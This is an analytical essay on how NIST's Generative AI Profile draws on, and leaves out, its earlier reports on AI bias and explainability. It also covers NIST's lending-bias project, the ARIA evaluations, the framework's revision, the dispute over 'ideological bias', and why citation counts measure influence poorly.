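A profile takes outcomes from the Core and suggests actions for a particular technology or sector. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024; the "Generative AI Profile") covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required NIST to write it.

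NIST lists the bias report among the Profile's references and links to it at the start of the section on harmful bias, but it does not list the explainability report. This may be partly because of who contributed. The eight staff members and guest researchers NIST thanks by name include Schwartz and Hall from the bias report and Tabassi from its first draft, but not Greene or anyone else who wrote the explainability report. Some of them may have belonged to the wider public working group. That group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents, so explanation was not one of its main subjects.

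The link to the bias report accompanies general remarks, including that AI systems "can increase the speed and scale at which harmful biases manifest". This wording is slightly firmer than the framework's final text. It could have come from the bias report or from the framework's drafts, which have similar warnings.

NIST does not set out the three categories of bias in that section. Their content is in the Profile, but under two different risks:

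| Category in the bias report | Risk in the Profile | What NIST mentions there |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Harmful bias or homogenization | AI that amplifies historical, societal and systemic biases |
| Computational and statistical | Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse performance for some groups or languages, possibly because of unrepresentative training data |
| Human-cognitive | Human-AI configuration | Automation bias, over-reliance, unjustified aversion to AI |

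NIST has good reason to treat over-reliance separately, since it causes harm unrelated to discrimination. A doctor who trusts a chatbot's false summary of a patient's records may prescribe the wrong treatment, whoever the patient is. NIST also notes that automation bias can make other biases worse. But its section on over-reliance links to psychological research on how people respond to algorithms, not to the bias report, and an organization that looks up only "harmful bias" will read mostly about models and data.

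The suggested actions under MEASURE 2.11 have the same emphasis. NIST recommends testing output against benchmarks, comparing performance across groups, consulting affected communities, examining training data and checking how much of that data is synthetic. None of these actions deals with the judgment of the person who reads the output.

NIST recommends measuring "systemic bias", but it uses the term differently from Schwartz and colleagues. One of its suggested benchmarks is Winogender, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. A model that handles the two versions differently may have learned a stereotype about who does which job. That stereotype is a trace of systemic bias, which Schwartz and colleagues define as bias in the rules and habits of institutions. A pronoun test can't show how those institutions work, such as how a hospital decides whom to promote.

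NIST narrows the subject further in a footnote. It explains that it is hard to choose a baseline for harm when a system treats groups differently, so the Profile highlights cases in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI. If a company's recruiters had unfairly rejected older applicants for years and its new hiring tool rejected them at the same rate, the tool would not be such a case, although inherited discrimination of this kind is central to the bias report.

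The Profile gives little advice on explanation. It has two actions for MEASURE 2.9, while the Playbook has 11. One lists technical methods, such as changing part of a prompt to see how the output changes, and the other lists facts about a model that its developers should document. Neither action includes checking whether users understand an explanation or whether it is accurate.

False explanations come up instead under confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a system presents confidently. NIST warns that a system may produce "confabulated logic or citations" to justify an answer, which can lead people to trust it too much. This is close to explanation accuracy, the third of the four principles. But NIST's example is that language models sometimes give logical steps for a wrong answer, and Phillips and colleagues treated whether an answer is correct as a separate problem from whether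 its explanation is accurate. Checking the answer would not show whether the model had used those steps.

Confabulation is also a failure to respect knowledge limits, because the system answers when it should decline. NIST reprints MEASURE 2.6, which refers to operating beyond "knowledge limits", but none of the seven actions listed under it involves testing whether a system declines questions it can't answer reliably. They mostly concern harmful content, security and misuse.

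### Bias in lending and the ARIA evaluations

The most direct follow-up to the bias report is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, where NIST works with companies on practical guidance. *Mitigating AI/ML Bias in Context* (Vassilev, Booth and Souppaya 2022), the draft plan for the project, came out on the same day as the framework's second draft. Apostol Vassilev had also co-written the bias report, but Greene did not co-write the plan.

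Because bias depends so much on context, a general report can't provide specific guidance for a particular lender. The project therefore takes one setting at a time, starting with consumer credit. In NIST's *Powerful AI Is Already Here*, Vassilev explains that credit affects nearly everyone, and that even within lending the right approach varies, since a mortgage involves much more checking than a car loan. Vassilev calls the project a "next step" from the bias report and promises to map its findings to the report's principles.

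The project has kept the report's socio-technical approach. According to the abstract of NIST's final plan (2022), the project combines commercial and open-source tools with Dioptra, NIST's platform for testing datasets and models, and examines how bias relates to cybersecurity. The abstract does not mention explanations, although US lenders must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal.

One of the project's questions, which the bias report left open, is whether the biases of a loan officer and an AI system add up or cancel out when the two work together. Vassilev raised this in FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*, saying that "no one seems to know" and that people wrongly assume a human reviewer solves the problem. A year later, Vassilev was still asking the question and planned to study it with lenders. The answer would show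 whether the report's warnings about human reviewers hold in a real business, and how a bank should respond.

NIST's *Mitigating AI/ML Bias in Context* (2022), the notice announcing the final plan, promised a free practice guide. The notice, last updated in February 2025, still describes that guide as future work.

Greene's later work on evaluation is in a different program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *Craig Greenberg (Fed)* (2019), a staff page that also includes newer publications, lists Greene as a co-author of the program's planning manual and the report on its pilot, in which five organizations took part. The manual describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application.

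Three of the manual's seven authors had worked on the earlier reports: Greene on both, Hall on bias and Mark Przybocki on explainability. NIST's short summaries of the manual and the pilot mention neither report. These three probably brought some of the same thinking to ARIA, but they may also have changed their minds or taken on different problems.

### The revision of the framework

NIST is revising the AI RMF and says it will update the Playbook afterward. Its notices include no date or draft. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to one of the notices.

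For now, NIST's website still has version 1.0 of the framework, including the characteristics on explainability and fairness. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a new profile of the framework, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The White House's list does not include fairness, bias or explainability, so the effect on the passages that cite the two reports depends on how broadly NIST interprets DEI. A narrow edit might remove the Core's category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion (GOVERN 3) and scattered words such as "equitable". A broad edit could rewrite the section on fairness. Of the three categories of bias, systemic bias would then be the most likely to change, because its definition concerns institutions that disadvantage some groups. Computational and statistical bias is easier to defend on grounds of accuracy,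 since an unrepresentative sample can make a model wrong. Nothing on the list is obviously connected to explainability. These are guesses based on one sentence of instructions.

Revising the framework would not withdraw the bias report, which is a separate publication. But fewer people would find the report if NIST deleted the framework's reference to it.

The framework's name is uncertain. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although legal definitions have not changed so far. NIST's main topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) but still lists the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework.

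### The dispute over "ideological bias"

NIST had already changed its instructions to outside researchers. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), drawing on a report in Wired, describes a new agreement for scientists who work with NIST's US AI Safety Institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Under the previous agreement, NIST had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce.

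The stated reasons are human flourishing and competitiveness. Smith also links the wording to a January 2025 executive order, which called for AI systems free from "engineered social agendas". The concern seems to be that developers who adjust a model in the name of fairness may be building their own politics into it.

Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, replies that researchers can measure unfairness in AI. Smith and colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Compared with its responses to standard American and British English, its responses to the other varieties showed 9% lower comprehension, 25% more demeaning content and 19% more stereotyping. In another study Smith co-wrote, 16% of the pictures image generators made of financial analysts included women, who hold about 44% of those jobs in the US. Smith argues that such products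 work badly for many customers, which hurts competitiveness. In March 2025, researchers released a public statement affirming a scientific consensus that AI can worsen discrimination.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that bias in AI is a political invention, but they don't settle what a fair system should do. An image generator could match the present share of women among financial analysts or show equal numbers of men and women, and measurement can't determine which is fairer. Vassilev makes a similar point about lending in the NIST article, observing that ideas of fair credit have changed since the first interest-bearing loans in Mesopotamia and that mathematics can't easily define fairness. The government's worry about hidden values has some merit here, but dropping fairness from the list of skills leaves fewer people equipped to make such choices openly.

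The two aims are also compatible. The bias report's categories would cover a chatbot that favored one party, whether the slant came from its developers or its training text. Researchers looking for political slant would need many of the methods that fairness researchers use.

### Outside judgments and signs of use

In a *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021), the groups criticized NIST's draft of the bias report for concentrating on fixing the algorithm, which they called "unhelpful and dangerously idealistic". They argued that technical safeguards could never fully remove the risk of bias. In the final version, Schwartz and colleagues similarly warn against treating AI as a quick fix for complex social problems. The groups' complaint now applies better to the Playbook and the Profile, where most of the actions on bias concern data and models.

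Cynthia Khoo, then an associate at Georgetown Law's privacy and technology center, viewed the final report more favorably. In an interview soon after publication, Khoo told FedScoop that it had no shortcomings serious enough for NIST to revisit it, given that more specific guidance would follow. Khoo praised its advice to consult marginalized groups and experts from outside engineering, and its attention to history and power. Khoo had also pushed for one of the report's warnings in comments on the draft.

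Khoo proposed judging the report by whether it would "actually prevent the development or deployment of harmful or discriminatory algorithmic technologies". That is a demanding test and the right one, but success would be hard to observe. A bank that abandoned a discriminatory model after reading the report, for example, would have little reason to tell anyone.

The available evidence of use is mostly about the framework and the Profile. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes the Profile in its AI governance framework, and FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1* refers to the section on harmful bias. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) matches the Profile's items to a private catalogue of security and privacy controls. Both show that people who write compliance material expect customers to ask about the Profile, but not that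 a company has changed a model, a hiring process or a loan decision.

One can reasonably argue that guidance like this changes little. The OECD's policy database, in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), classifies the framework as non-binding and voluntary. A lender could therefore calculate one fairness metric, ignore how its loan officers use the scores and still truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF.

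The usual reply is that voluntary guidance becomes harder to ignore once courts, regulators or customers treat it as the normal standard of care. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine takes this view in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), observing that many authorities cite NIST's guidance. It suggests that companies may be able to cite their adoption of the Profile's practices as a defense against claims of negligence or bias. This is a legal prediction and isn't based on a count of cases. The bias report disclaims any legal defense, but a company can still offer its careful practices as evidence that it acted reasonably.

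That incentive encourages companies to do what they can document. Under the Profile, a lender would qualify for its defense with benchmark results and records of its training data. NIST left out some of the two reports' advice, such as dealing with institutional habits or checking whether a refusal letter gives the model's real reason. Following that advice would add less to the lender's evidence unless another law required it.

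### Why citation counts are a poor substitute

None of these assessments isolates the effect of the two reports. To do that, researchers would have to compare organizations that used the reports with similar ones that did not, on results such as error rates for different groups or the accuracy of explanations. A comparison group would be hard to find, because a company that has never opened the bias report may still have learned the report's three categories from the AI RMF or read the academic work that Schwartz and colleagues relied on.

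Citations are easier to count, but they show only that an author mentioned a report. The report may be central to the paper's argument or mentioned only in passing in its introduction. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, for example, published a summary of the bias report that helped spread its argument, but the summary is not evidence that anyone acted on the report. Citation counts also miss indirect influence, because a company that took a report's categories from the framework would cite the framework instead of the report.

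Both problems with counting citations appear in the Generative AI Profile. It links to the bias report once, beside some general remarks, in a section that leaves out the report's three-part scheme. It does not cite the explainability report, although it reprints that report's phrase "knowledge limits".
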